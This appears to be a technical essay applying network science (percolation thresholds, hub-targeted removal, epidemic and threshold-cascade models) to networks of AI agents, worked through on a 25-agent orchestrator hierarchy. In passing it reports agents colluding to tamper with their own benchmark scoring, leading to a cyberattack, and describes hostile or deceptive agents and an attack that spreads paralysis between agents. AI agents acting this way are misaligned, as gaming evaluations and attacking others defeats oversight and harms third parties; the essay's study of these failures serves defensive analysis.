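# Cascading failure, percolation and hub vulnerability in networks of AI agents

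## Networks, hubs and the kinds of failure an AI agent can have

A network of AI agents is a group of AI programs that send each other messages, hand each other tasks and share tools and records. Network science, which models systems as points joined by connections, has exact results about how such systems break. One of the best known concerns hubs, the few points with far more connections or traffic than most others. A network that depends on hubs usually keeps working when random points fail, but it can fall apart when a handful of hubs fail. Many networks of AI agents have hubs, such as an agent that hands out all the tasks or a shared memory that every agent reads. If a few agents mediate most interactions, does the network have the same weakness?

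*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "network effects" among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. It describes two ways hubs can form without anyone planning them. First, AI systems may choose to deal with other AI systems because they answer faster, cost less or are more compatible, and those systems can become more central than anyone intended. Second, only well-resourced developers can train a leading model, so a great many agents run on a few models, and those models become the critical points. In this second case the hubs are models, not agents, and agents that share a model can all make the same mistake without passing it to one another. This is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, in which earlier failures cause later ones.

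In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, and took their examples of collapse from power grids, flash crashes and ecosystems. Researchers can now observe large groups of agents directly. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. These agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, hundreds of thousands of agents have formed communities with a steep hierarchy of interactions.

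### The vocabulary of networks

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. Other fields call these vertices and edges, sites and bonds, or actors and ties (Newman, *The structure and function of complex networks*). In a network of agents, the nodes are the agents and any resources they share, and a link means that one node can send something to another.

A link is directed if traffic runs along it only one way, which limits where a failure can spread. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can pick up an error from it without being able to introduce one. Longer routes can also run only one way, because, as *Random graphs as models of networks* points out, a path from A to B does not guarantee a path back.

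A node's degree is its number of links. Where links have directions, a node has an in-degree and an out-degree. If the danger is a false claim, the in-degree counts the sources that could mislead the node, and the out-degree counts the agents it could mislead at once. Every link has two ends, so a network with N nodes and L links has an average degree of ⟨k⟩ = 2L/N. Degree is only a first guess at importance. Hammond and colleagues note that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded.

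The degree distribution, written p_k, gives the fraction of nodes that have degree k. Most of the theory deals with three shapes of this distribution. In a regular network, every node has the same degree, as in a ring where each node is linked to two neighbours. In a random network, every pair of nodes is linked with the same small probability, so the degrees bunch around the average in a Poisson distribution. A power-law network has many nodes with few links and a few nodes with very many, like an airline's route map with its many small airports and few enormous ones. Here p_k is proportional to k^−γ for some constant γ, so each doubling of the degree divides the number of nodes with that degree by 2^γ.

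Highly connected nodes are far more common in power-law networks than in random ones. In a random network with an average degree of 4, the chance that a node has 40 links is about 3 in 10^26. In a power-law network with γ = 2.5, nodes with 40 links are only about 316 times rarer than nodes with 4. Passaro and colleagues generated networks of this sort with 10,000 nodes and at least four links per node. About half of the nodes had four or five links, while 2.5% had between 36 and 100.

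In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási drew a random network and a power-law network, each with 130 nodes, 215 links and an average degree of 3.3. The five best-connected nodes reach 27% of the nodes in the random network and more than 60% in the power-law network. In larger simulations, power-law networks withstood random losses well but broke up quickly when the best-connected nodes were removed first.

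Hubs can arise without a designer. In the growth model that Albert and colleagues used, new nodes arrive one at a time, and each links to an existing node i with probability k_i / Σ_j k_j. A node with 20 links is therefore ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with two. This process is called preferential attachment, and Hammond and colleagues have it in mind when they write about AI systems choosing their partners. An engineer who draws up an organisation chart for agents also produces hubs, but the resulting degrees need not follow a power law. A network can thus depend on hubs without being "scale-free", the usual name for power-law networks. Newman cautions that this name describes only the degree distribution, not the network's other properties.

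A network's size also matters. In a network of a few dozen nodes, an analyst can sensibly ask which node is most crucial. Newman observes that in a network of a million, no single node has much effect, and the useful question is what percentage of nodes the network can lose. The theory of large networks is mostly about this percentage. AI agents work in teams of half a dozen as well as in very large populations, and a result that holds for the populations may be of little use for the teams.

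### Agents, orchestrators, workers and tool servers

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define a language-model agent as such a model plus the software that lets it carry out tasks by itself, including tools, memory and ways to communicate. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. A programmer fixes the steps of a workflow in advance, while an agent directs its own steps and use of tools. An analyst can read the links of a workflow from its code, but some links between agents may appear only while they work.

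An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. Larger systems can put supervisors in between, each of which takes a share of the task and runs its own workers. Reid and colleagues call the plain orchestrator layout "hub-and-spoke". They explain that an orchestrator's mistakes reach all the other agents because the agents below it generally do not see the full task. A worker that receives a badly chosen subtask may complete it perfectly and have little chance of noticing that the result is useless.

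A tool server is a program that lets agents do things a language model cannot do alone, such as search a database or send an email. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to such servers, a server offers tools, data and ready-made prompts, and it can run on the agent's own machine or remotely. A remote server typically handles many clients. A server may contain no language model and make no decisions, but it is still a node in the network and often a hub. The protocol is designed to prevent a server from reading a whole conversation or seeing into other servers. This separates servers from one another, but two agents that use the same server are still linked through it.

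### Stopping, misleading and attacking

Albert and colleagues studied failures in which a node malfunctions and drops out. An AI agent can fail this way, but it can also stay in the network and do damage through working links. The mathematics of missing nodes does not describe that second kind of failure.

An agent stops when its program crashes, the service it runs on goes down or its budget runs out. Its neighbours then receive nothing from it. Removal models suit this case because they delete a node with all its links and measure how much of the network stays connected. They suit it less well when one stopped agent can cause others to stop. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents, describes an attack called CORBA that spreads paralysis from agent to agent and does not depend on a particular network layout. A model that deletes a fixed set of nodes cannot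 represent this attack, because each blocked agent helps to block the next. The survey reserves the term "systemic collapse" for failures that spread through the network in this way, rather than the breakdown of one agent.

An agent that passes on a wrong claim keeps running, so a removal model would count it as healthy. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a manufacturer's supply chain, in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The error spreads because the purchasing agent trusts the forecast and does its job, working out the materials for 105,000 units and placing rush orders at premium prices.

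Contagion models, familiar from the study of disease, fit this kind of failure. A node catches the failure from its neighbours, either with some probability at each contact or only once enough of them have it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats errors among language-model agents as a contagion. In its experiments, errors planted with a manager spread much further than errors planted with a worker.

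Contagion models usually assume that a failure passes on unchanged, but a claim in ordinary language may change along the way. Hammond and colleagues tested this on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each article, then had the older GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite could add its own losses, so this differs from the spread of a single false claim. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by the standards of 2026, and no step in the chain restored lost facts, so the rate of decline is weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism still applies wherever each step loses something and no later step restores it.

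The connections a designer wants depend on whether the main worry is agents that stop or agents that mislead. Extra links let messages get around an agent that has stopped, but they also give false claims more ways to spread.

A hostile agent works against the others, either because an outsider has taken it over or because it pursues aims of its own. Correcting such an agent does not help, because it will go on repeating the wrong number even after being shown the right chart. Opinion dynamics models, in which agents keep revising their views in response to their neighbours, can represent hostile agents as committed agents, which promote one option and never change their minds. Passaro and colleagues used one such model, called the naming game. Agents meet in pairs, each produces one of two words, and both score if the words match. Ordinary agents choose a word based on their last five encounters,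 while committed agents always repeat the same one. The population starts out in agreement on the other word, and the researchers look for the smallest share of committed agents that overturns this agreement in at least half of the runs. In every condition they tested, that share was lowest when the committed agents were placed on the hubs.

A central position is also an advantage in much smaller groups. In the six-agent teams of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), an attacker at the centre of a star succeeded more often on average than one at its edge. However, committed agents are a crude model of a capable adversary, because they push their option openly from the first round. A real attacker could cooperate until the decisive moment, or tell different neighbours different things.

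One incident can involve all of these failures, as when a hostile agent plants a false figure, honest agents copy it, and a program that acts on it crashes. A "corrupted member" is any agent whose output is wrong or hostile, whether through accident, outside takeover or its own aims. The term excludes agents that have merely stopped. A failure's seed is the node or nodes where it starts.

### A hierarchy of 25 agents

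A team of 25 agents might have one orchestrator, four supervisors and twenty workers. The orchestrator is linked to each supervisor, and each supervisor is linked to five workers of its own. Tasks travel down these links and results travel back up, so every link runs both ways. Supervisors have no links to one another, and neither do workers.

| Role | Number of agents | Neighbours | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
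| Orchestrator | 1 | Four supervisors | 4 |
| Supervisor | 4 | The orchestrator and five workers | 6 |
| Worker | 20 | One supervisor | 1 |

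## How many nodes a network can lose before it falls apart

If one of the 25 agents stops, the other 24 may no longer all be able to reach each other. Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics and statistical physics, studies the same problem in very large networks. At first, the largest connected piece loses little more than the failed nodes themselves. As more nodes fail, it shrinks faster, and once a certain fraction of the nodes have failed, only small fragments remain.

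A network falls apart when it loses its giant component, the connected piece that contains a fixed share of all nodes however large the network grows. The percolation threshold is the fraction of nodes lost at which this happens.

### The condition for a giant component

A search for a giant component can start at any node and follow links outward, keeping count of the links not yet followed. Each step uses up one link, and arriving at a node of degree k adds k − 1 new ones, so the count changes by k − 2. It falls by one at a dead end, stays level at a node with two links and rises by 38 at a hub with 40. If the average change is negative, the search soon runs out of links, and the starting node lies in a small fragment. If the average change is positive, the search has a real chance of covering a fixed share of the network.

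This average has to allow for the way the search arrives at nodes. A hub with 40 links sits at the end of 40 links, so a randomly chosen link is ten times as likely to lead there as to a node with four. The chance of arriving at a node of degree k is k·p_k/⟨k⟩, and the average degree of the nodes on arrival is

κ = Σ k · (k·p_k/⟨k⟩) = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The count of open links therefore changes by κ − 2 per step, and a giant component exists when κ is greater than 2. This is the Molloy–Reed condition, after Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed, who proved it in 1995 for networks in which each node has a set degree and the wiring is otherwise random.

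Their proof excludes large hubs by requiring the largest degree to stay below roughly the fourth root of the number of nodes, which is 10 in a network of 10,000. *How to determine if a random graph with a fixed degree sequence* (Joos, Perarnau and colleagues, 2016) shows what can go wrong without such a limit. In one case, a single hub has 202 links and the other 10,200 nodes have one link each. Here κ is about 4.9, far above 2, because squaring the hub's degree makes it dominate the average. Yet the hub and its neighbours form a star with 2% of the nodes, and all the other nodes are in pairs. A search that reaches the hub gains 201 open links, but each leads to a node with no other links.

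Joos and colleagues proved a corrected condition that covers almost any list of degrees. It involves setting aside the best-connected nodes, as few as needed to bring κ for the rest down to 2. A giant component exists if the nodes set aside hold at least a fixed share of all link ends, not counting those of nodes with exactly two links. In the star example, that share is 2% and shrinks as the network grows. In a power-law network with exponent 2.5 and a minimum degree of one, the nodes set aside are roughly those with seven or more links. They hold about 30% of the link ends at any large size, so the network has a giant component.

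### Losing nodes at random

Suppose now that a fraction f of the nodes stops at random. A node at the end of a link still has κ − 1 onward links on average, but each of them leads to a working node only with probability 1 − f. The search keeps growing as long as (κ − 1)(1 − f) is greater than 1, so the giant component vanishes at

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1),

with κ taken from the intact network. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, reached this result through the degrees of the survivors. Each surviving node keeps any given link with probability 1 − f, which changes κ to κ(1 − f) + f. Setting that equal to 2 gives the same formula. According to *Network Science*, a textbook by Albert-László Barabási, the threshold is also the same when links fail at random instead of nodes.

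In a random network the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so ⟨k²⟩ = ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩ and κ = ⟨k⟩ + 1. An average degree of 4 gives κ = 5 and a critical loss of 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The surviving nodes form another random network with a lower average degree, so the size of the giant component can be calculated at any level of loss. After a loss of 50%, the average degree is 2 and about 80% of the survivors belong to the giant component. After 70%, the average degree is 1.2 and 31% of the survivors belong to it. At 75%, the survivors have an average of one working link each, and there is no longer a giant component.

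Power-law networks can survive much larger random losses. When the exponent γ is between 2 and 3, the average degree settles at a finite value as the network grows, but the average squared degree keeps increasing. This is because ever larger hubs appear, and squaring their degrees more than offsets their rarity. κ therefore grows without limit, and the critical loss approaches 100%. Random failures mostly remove nodes with few links, and the remaining hubs keep the surviving nodes connected. The effect disappears for γ above 3. In simulations with an exponent of 3.5, Cohen and colleagues found that the network collapsed after losing about 50% of its nodes.

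Real networks are finite, so the share of nodes they can lose depends on the size of the largest hub. For an exponent of 2.5, Cohen and colleagues estimated κ at about the cube root of the number of nodes. A network of a thousand nodes would then have κ = 10 and a critical loss of 89%, and a network of a million would have κ = 100 and a critical loss of 99%. From this they concluded that the Internet would survive the random loss of over 99% of its nodes, though researchers dispute whether the Internet fits this kind of model.

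Other calculations give lower figures. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues used the same exponent but made nodes with more than about 100 links very rare, as they might be if capacity is limited. They got a critical loss of 83%. For a map of 192,244 Internet routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, κ is 37.91, so the formula gives a critical loss of 97%. *Network Science* puts the actual figure at 92%.

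The largest piece may also be of little use long before it vanishes. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied finite networks with roughly the Internet's distribution of degrees. When half of the nodes had failed, only about a quarter of the survivors were still in the giant component, and no giant component remained once more than 90% had failed. Many nodes in such a network have only one link, so losing that neighbour cuts them off. The 99% figure is badly misleading for an operator who needs most of the surviving machines to reach each other.

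### Removing the best-connected nodes first

Albert and colleagues simulated a random network and a power-law network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They deleted nodes either at random or, to imitate an attack, starting with the best-connected and recounting links after each deletion. Deleting a random 5% of the power-law network's nodes left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. After they had deleted about 18% of its nodes by attack, only small fragments of the power-law network remained.

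The same attack broke up maps of real networks after deleting a smaller share of their nodes. One map showed the Internet as 6,209 separately run networks with 12,200 links between them. Deleting the most connected 2.5% more than tripled the distances between those that remained, and the large piece broke up at about 3%, or some 190 nodes. A sample of the web with 325,729 pages fell apart when 6.7% of them were deleted.

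The web figure is the less certain of the two. Albert and Barabási explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* that the attack ranked pages by outgoing links because anyone can count those on the page itself, whereas counting incoming links takes a map of the whole web. Web links also run one way, so whether two pages belong to the same piece can depend on the starting point.

In their 2000 experiment, Albert and colleagues gave a threshold of about 28% for their random network, under both random loss and attack. With an average degree of 4, the formula gives 75% for random loss. Simulations in *Network Science* support the formula, since a random network with an average degree of 2 collapses at about 50%, as the formula predicts. The original comparison therefore makes random networks look much more fragile to random loss than they are.

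The theory of targeted removal needs only a small change to the earlier argument. Callaway and colleagues solved the general case, in which a node's chance of surviving can depend on its degree in any way. For an attack that deletes every node with more than K links, a search can pass only through nodes with K links or fewer. The giant component vanishes when the average number of onward links through such nodes falls to one:

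Σ (k − 1) · k·p_k/⟨k⟩ = 1, summed over degrees k up to K.

Callaway and colleagues found that, with an exponent of 2.7, deleting the best-connected 1% of nodes is enough to break up the network, and that this 1% includes every node with more than about 10 links. Deleting only the few largest hubs will therefore not break it up. The network is fragile if judged by the number of nodes deleted, but less so if judged by how far down the ranking the attack has to go.

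A second derivation, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, separates the damage from an attack into two effects. The attack removes the hubs, which lowers the largest degree in the network, and it cuts the links between the hubs and other nodes. Because the wiring is random, the second effect is equivalent to a random loss of links among the remaining nodes. With an exponent of 2.5, the best-connected 1% of nodes hold about 22% of all link ends, so removing them also removes more than a fifth of the other nodes' links. Distances between nodes also grow before the network collapses. Close to the threshold, a piece four times as large has distances twice as long, whereas in a well-connected network the extra size would add only a step or so.

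Cohen and colleagues calculated the critical fraction by treating degrees as if they could take any value, not just whole numbers. Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, redid the calculation with whole-number degrees and found that such networks are much weaker than the approximation suggests. For an exponent of 2.5 and degrees from one upward, the critical fraction is about 1.8%, not 5.6%.

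The error came from miscounting dead ends, the nodes with a single link. The threshold is very sensitive to how many there are. The power-law model that Albert and colleagues simulated has no dead ends, because each new node arrives with two links. For that model's degrees, the exact condition gives a threshold of about 17%, close to the 18% they measured. In a randomly wired network with the same exponent but degrees that start at one, 83% of the nodes are dead ends, and removing the 0.2% of nodes with the most links is enough to break the network apart. A hub of a given size is far more critical when its neighbours have no other links than when they also connect to each other.

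Real networks vary just as widely. *Network Science* gives estimated thresholds for ten of them, including these seven:

| Network | Critical loss, random | Critical loss, best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 92% | 4% |
| Protein interactions | 88% | 6% |
| World Wide Web | 88% | 12% |
| Internet routers | 92% | 16% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |
| Film actors who appeared together | 98% | 55% |
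| Citations between papers | 96% | 76% |

All seven networks withstand random loss better than attack, but the gap ranges from 20 to 88 percentage points. The actor and citation networks have very high average degrees, which leaves many routes intact when the hubs are removed. *Scale-free networks resistant to intentional attacks* (2007) likewise found real networks, already classed as power-law networks, that stay connected after an attack on up to 70% of their nodes. The 16% for Internet routers is five times the 3% that Albert and colleagues found on their coarser map. Each percentage applies to the map it was measured on and can't be assumed to hold for another network just because both have hubs.

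### Counting the damage in a team of 25

For a small team, the average distance between nodes is a poor measure of damage, because nodes in different pieces have no path between them to measure. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues compare two networks of five nodes in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*. In the first, all five can reach each other, at an average distance of 1.3 links. In the second, three nodes form a triangle and the other two have no links. The average distance within the triangle alone is 1, so the broken network appears better.

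Counting the pairs of nodes that can still reach each other avoids this problem. The 25-agent hierarchy starts with all 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs connected.

| Agent lost | What remains | Connected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | One group of 25 | 300 |
| A worker | One group of 24 | 276 |
| A supervisor | One group of 19 and five isolated workers | 171 |
| The orchestrator | Four groups of six | 60 |

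A randomly chosen agent is a worker in 20 cases out of 25, a supervisor in four and the orchestrator in one. One random loss therefore leaves an average of (20 × 276 + 4 × 171 + 60) / 25, or about 251, connected pairs. Losing the orchestrator removes 240 pairs, almost five times the average loss of 49.

Ranking agents by degree does not identify the most damaging first loss. Each supervisor has six links and the orchestrator only four, so an attacker who goes by degree removes a supervisor first. That leaves 171 connected pairs, while removing the orchestrator would leave 60. The most damaging two losses are the orchestrator and one supervisor, which leave 45 pairs, compared with 78 after losing two supervisors. With three losses, removing three supervisors does the most damage, leaving 21 pairs, compared with 30 after losing the orchestrator and two supervisors. Losing all four supervisors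 isolates every remaining agent.

The formula for random loss overestimates how well the team holds together. The degrees add up to 48 and their squares to 180, so κ = 180/48 = 3.75 and the critical loss is 1 − 1/2.75, or 64%, which is 16 agents. But losing the orchestrator or any supervisor splits the team, so the first random loss has a one in five chance of splitting it. After five random losses, an average of only about 115 of the 190 pairs of surviving agents are still connected. After 16, the average is about six of 36 pairs. The decline is gradual, with no abrupt change at 64%.

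The threshold for falling apart is sharp only in very large networks, where chance differences between one set of losses and another even out. In a team of 25, each agent is 4% of the network, and the outcome depends heavily on which agents stop.

The formula would not apply to a team just because it was larger. With 1,000 supervisors and 5,000 workers under one orchestrator, κ rises to about 87 and the predicted critical loss to nearly 99%, but losing the orchestrator alone leaves no connected group larger than six agents. The formula uses only the degrees and assumes that the wiring is otherwise random. With random wiring, about half of the supervisors' links would lead to other supervisors, and much of the team would stay connected without the orchestrator, whereas in the real hierarchy no supervisor is linked to another.

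The third difference is loops. The derivation ignores them because a search of a large random network rarely returns to a node it has already visited until it has covered much of the network. But a random network well above its threshold contains many long loops, which give messages a way around a lost node. The networks that Albert and colleagues simulated had 20,000 links for 10,000 nodes, about twice the minimum needed to connect them. The team has 24 links for 25 agents, exactly the minimum, so it is a tree, a network without loops. Only one route joins any two agents, and losing an agent along that route cuts them off from each other.

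Cohen and colleagues note that their formula is also exact for Cayley trees, infinite trees where every node has the same degree. This result does not carry over to the team. In an infinite tree where every node has three links, the critical loss is 50%, but this means only that below that level some branch of working nodes still goes on forever. Even then, each loss cuts the tree into separate pieces.

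The pair count also has a weakness, because it weights every pair equally. Two workers under different supervisors may never need to exchange a message, but every worker needs a route to the orchestrator to receive tasks. If only the orchestrator's 24 pairs count, losing a worker leaves 23, losing a supervisor leaves 18 and losing the orchestrator leaves none. The 60 pairs that survive the orchestrator's loss are all inside groups of six that no longer receive work.

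## How failures spread from neighbour to neighbour

Deleting nodes from a network shows what is left after a failure, but not how one failure causes the next. Most theory on spreading uses one of two rules. In simple contagion, each contact with a failed neighbour has an independent chance of passing on the failure, as when an agent copies a wrong figure from a source it reads. In threshold contagion, a node fails only when enough of its neighbours have failed, as when an agent gives up its own answer only after several others contradict it. Hubs help simple contagion spread but can stop threshold contagion.

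### When a small simple contagion grows

The usual starting point is the susceptible-infected-susceptible model of diseases that people can catch repeatedly, which Porter and Gleeson (2014) describe in *Dynamical Systems on Networks*. A healthy node can catch the failure from any failed neighbour, and a failed node eventually recovers but can fail again. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) uses a version that runs in rounds. In each round, a failed node passes the failure to each healthy neighbour with probability β and recovers with probability δ. In a team of agents, β might be the chance that an agent accepts a neighbour's false claim in one exchange, and δ the chance that a check corrects it.

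Let p_i(t) be the probability that node i is in a failed state in round t. As long as failures are rare, these probabilities are small and their products are negligible, which leaves

p_i(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)·p_i(t) + β·Σ p_j(t), summed over the neighbours j of node i.

The first term is the chance that the node had already failed and did not recover. The second is the chance that it caught the failure from a neighbour.

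The links can be written as a table A, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share a link and a 0 otherwise. After enough rounds, the probabilities settle into fixed proportions, and applying A to them multiplies each one by the same number λ, the largest eigenvalue of A, also called its spectral radius. From then on, each probability is multiplied by 1 − δ + βλ per round, so the failure grows if β/δ is above 1/λ, the epidemic threshold, and shrinks if it is below.

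The radius is easy to work out for simple layouts. In a complete network, where each of n nodes is linked to every other, all nodes have the same probability and each has n − 1 neighbours, so λ = n − 1. In a star, let x be the centre's probability and y that of each of its k outer nodes. Then λx = ky and λy = x, so λ² = k and the radius is √k.

In the 25-agent hierarchy, the orchestrator is linked to four supervisors, each linked to five workers. Agents in the same role have equal entries in the leading eigenvector, so let x be the entry for the orchestrator, y for a supervisor and z for a worker. The equations are λx = 4y, λy = x + 5z and λz = y, which give λ² = 4 + 5 = 9. The spectral radius is therefore 3, and a small failure grows if β/δ exceeds 1/3. If checks correct a failed agent with 30% probability each round (δ), the failure grows once its chance of passing along a link each round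 (β) exceeds 10%.

| Layout | Spectral radius | β/δ needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor and five workers | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| The 25-agent hierarchy | 3 | 0.33 |
| One orchestrator and 24 workers | 4.90 | 0.20 |
| 25 agents, all linked to each other | 24 | 0.04 |

The equations also rank the agents by how much a failure that starts with each one affects later growth. In this approximation, the effect is proportional to the agent's value in the solution, where x, y and z are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1. A failure that starts with the orchestrator therefore has four times the effect of one that starts with a worker. The orchestrator matters more than a supervisor by this measure too, in the ratio 4 to 3.

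Hoang and Nguyen proved that no part of a network has a lower threshold than the whole. At a β/δ of 0.4, for instance, a failure would die out in an isolated branch of the hierarchy but grow in the connected team. They illustrated the result with a map of contacts between 369 residents of the English town of Haslemere, divided into eight communities. At a β/δ of 0.296, the infection persisted in all eight, including two where it would have died out if they had been isolated. They calculated this from the model's equations for the probabilities instead of simulating random infections, so it doesn't test whether those equations are accurate.

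### How far to trust the growth condition

The equations overestimate how fast failures spread because they treat the states of neighbouring nodes as independent. A node that has just failed has usually caught the failure from a neighbour that is still failed. It cannot pass the failure back to that neighbour, so it has fewer neighbours to infect than the equations assume.

*Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) measures this error in random networks where every node has three links. These networks have a spectral radius of 3, like the 25-agent team, so the predicted threshold is again 1/3. In simulations, the failure persisted only above about 0.545.

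Any error in the threshold 1/λ is on the safe side. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) reviews proofs that a failure dies out quickly whenever β/δ is below 1/λ. In a continuous-time version of the model, a failure lasts on average at most (ln N + 1)/(1 − λβ/δ) times the average recovery time of one node. For the 25-agent team at half its threshold, this limit is about 8.4 recovery times. But a β/δ above 1/3 does not guarantee that a failure will take hold in the team.

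On a finite network the failure always dies out eventually, because at some point every failed node happens to recover before passing it on. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, explain that the threshold therefore separates short outbreaks from extremely long ones. Below it, the expected duration grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, while above it the duration grows exponentially with some power of that number. With 25 nodes the two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart, and the change at the threshold is gradual.

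The direction of the links matters too. If messages in the hierarchy ran only downwards, no failure could return to an agent it had come from, so the spectral radius would be 0 and no value of β/δ would produce sustained growth. The radius measures whether a failure can keep itself going, not how much damage it does before it dies out, so a single failure at the top could still reach all 24 other agents.

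### Why hubs keep a simple contagion alive

A hub and its neighbours form a star, and the network's spectral radius is at least as large as the star's. The threshold is therefore at most 1/√k for a hub with k links, which is 0.1 for 100 links and 0.01 for 10,000. A failed hub passes the failure to some of its neighbours before it recovers, and they soon pass it back, so the star can keep the failure going by itself and spread it to the rest of the network.

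In a power-law network, the largest hub grows with the network, so the contagion threshold falls towards zero. According to Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, it falls roughly as 1/√k_max when the exponent γ is above 2.5, where k_max is the largest degree. When γ is between 2 and 2.5, it falls as 1/κ, where κ is the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ from the percolation formula. The threshold falls towards zero even when γ is above 3. Such networks fall apart after a limited random loss because their hubs are too rare to hold them together, but those hubs can still keep a contagion alive.

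This result depends on nodes being able to fail repeatedly. In the susceptible-infected-recovered model, a node that recovers is immune, so a hub can fail only once. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated this model on power-law networks with an exponent of 4.5. The threshold stayed near 0.31 as the networks grew, well above the 0.06 to 0.11 calculated from the spectral radius. In this model, each link gets only one chance to carry the failure, so the final spread can be calculated as percolation over links. In a large random network, a failure can spread widely only if each link transmits it with a probability above 1/(κ − 1).

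*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows how the radius can mislead once nodes become immune. A ring has a radius of 2, so the growth condition predicts a large outbreak when a failed node has more than a 50% chance of infecting each neighbour before it recovers. But the failure can spread only one node at a time in each direction, and it stops in that direction the first time a node doesn't infect the next. Even with a 90% chance, it reaches only about 19 nodes on average, however large the ring.

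The right model for AI agents depends on what happens after an agent is corrected. An agent that keeps a record of its mistake may be immune to the same false claim, while one that starts each task afresh can accept it again.

The threshold can be exactly zero only in infinite networks. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that real networks are finite and their nodes can handle only so many contacts, and that both limits keep the threshold above zero. They also warn against ignoring hubs just because the threshold is above zero. A calculation that gives every node the average degree can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

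### When one failure can topple a network

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied populations whose members choose between two options by watching their neighbours. A node switches once a fraction φ of its neighbours have switched, and it never switches back. The same rule can describe failures. With φ = 0.18, a node with five links fails as soon as one neighbour fails, because 1/5 is more than 0.18, but a node with six links fails only after two neighbours have.

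In general, one failed neighbour is enough to topple a node with at most 1/φ links. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable and all others stable. When a cascade starts from a single node in a large random network, almost no node has two failed neighbours at first, so the failure can travel only through vulnerable nodes. The stable nodes might as well be missing at this stage. The condition for growth is therefore the one that Callaway and colleagues found for a giant component to survive the deletion of the best-connected nodes, with 1/φ in place of their limit K:

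Σ (k − 1) · k·p_k/⟨k⟩ > 1, summed over degrees k up to 1/φ.

For φ = 0.18 on a random network with Poisson degrees, the condition holds for average degrees between about 1.02 and 5.8. Below this range, the network has no giant component for the failure to travel through. Above it, most nodes have so many neighbours that one failed neighbour is not enough to make them fail. Adding links to a sparse network therefore makes large cascades possible at first, but adding many more prevents them. In a simple contagion, by contrast, extra links can only raise the spectral radius.

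Watts tested the theory by making single nodes fail in random networks of 10,000 nodes. Large cascades occurred in roughly the range the theory predicted. They usually spread to almost the entire connected part of the network, including stable nodes, many of which had several failed neighbours by then.

Large cascades were rarest but biggest near the upper end of the range. At an average degree of 6.14, slightly above the limit for infinite networks, 999 out of 1,000 trials ended after a few failures, and in the remaining trial almost the whole network failed. A long record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe.

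Two groups with the same average threshold can have different outcomes. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) shows this with groups of ten people who all watch each other. If the first person acts unprompted, the second after one other has acted, the third after two, and so on up to nine, all ten end up acting. If five act unprompted and the other five each wait for nine others, only five ever act. The average threshold is 4.5 in both groups. In Watts's networks, varying the thresholds between nodes widened the range of conditions under which a single failure could spread.

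### Starting with more than one failure

Watts's condition applies to very small seeds. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, found that a large enough seed can start a cascade in networks where his condition rules one out. With more initial failures, some stable nodes have two or more failed neighbours from the beginning.

Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, measured how many initial failures it took to trigger a network-wide cascade in random networks of 4,500 nodes with an average degree of 11.5. Only nodes with up to four links were vulnerable, about 1% of the total. When about 215 random nodes (4.8%) failed at the start, nearly the whole network failed in about a fifth of the runs. This never happened with somewhat fewer initial failures and always happened with somewhat more.

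In some of these cascades, the number of new failures per step fell close to zero and stayed there for a while before rising sharply. An operator who saw the number falling could wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

If many agents run on the same language model, a fault in it could create a seed of this size at once. Those initial failures would have a common cause, but they could still start a cascade among agents that run on other models.

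### Hubs as barriers and as seeds

A hub's vulnerability depends on the kind of contagion. In a simple contagion with β = 0.1, a node with three failed neighbours fails in the next round with a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, whether it has four links or 40. A hub is more at risk overall only because it is likely to have more failed neighbours. In a threshold contagion with φ = 0.18, a node with four links fails after one neighbour has failed, while a node with 40 links fails only after eight have.

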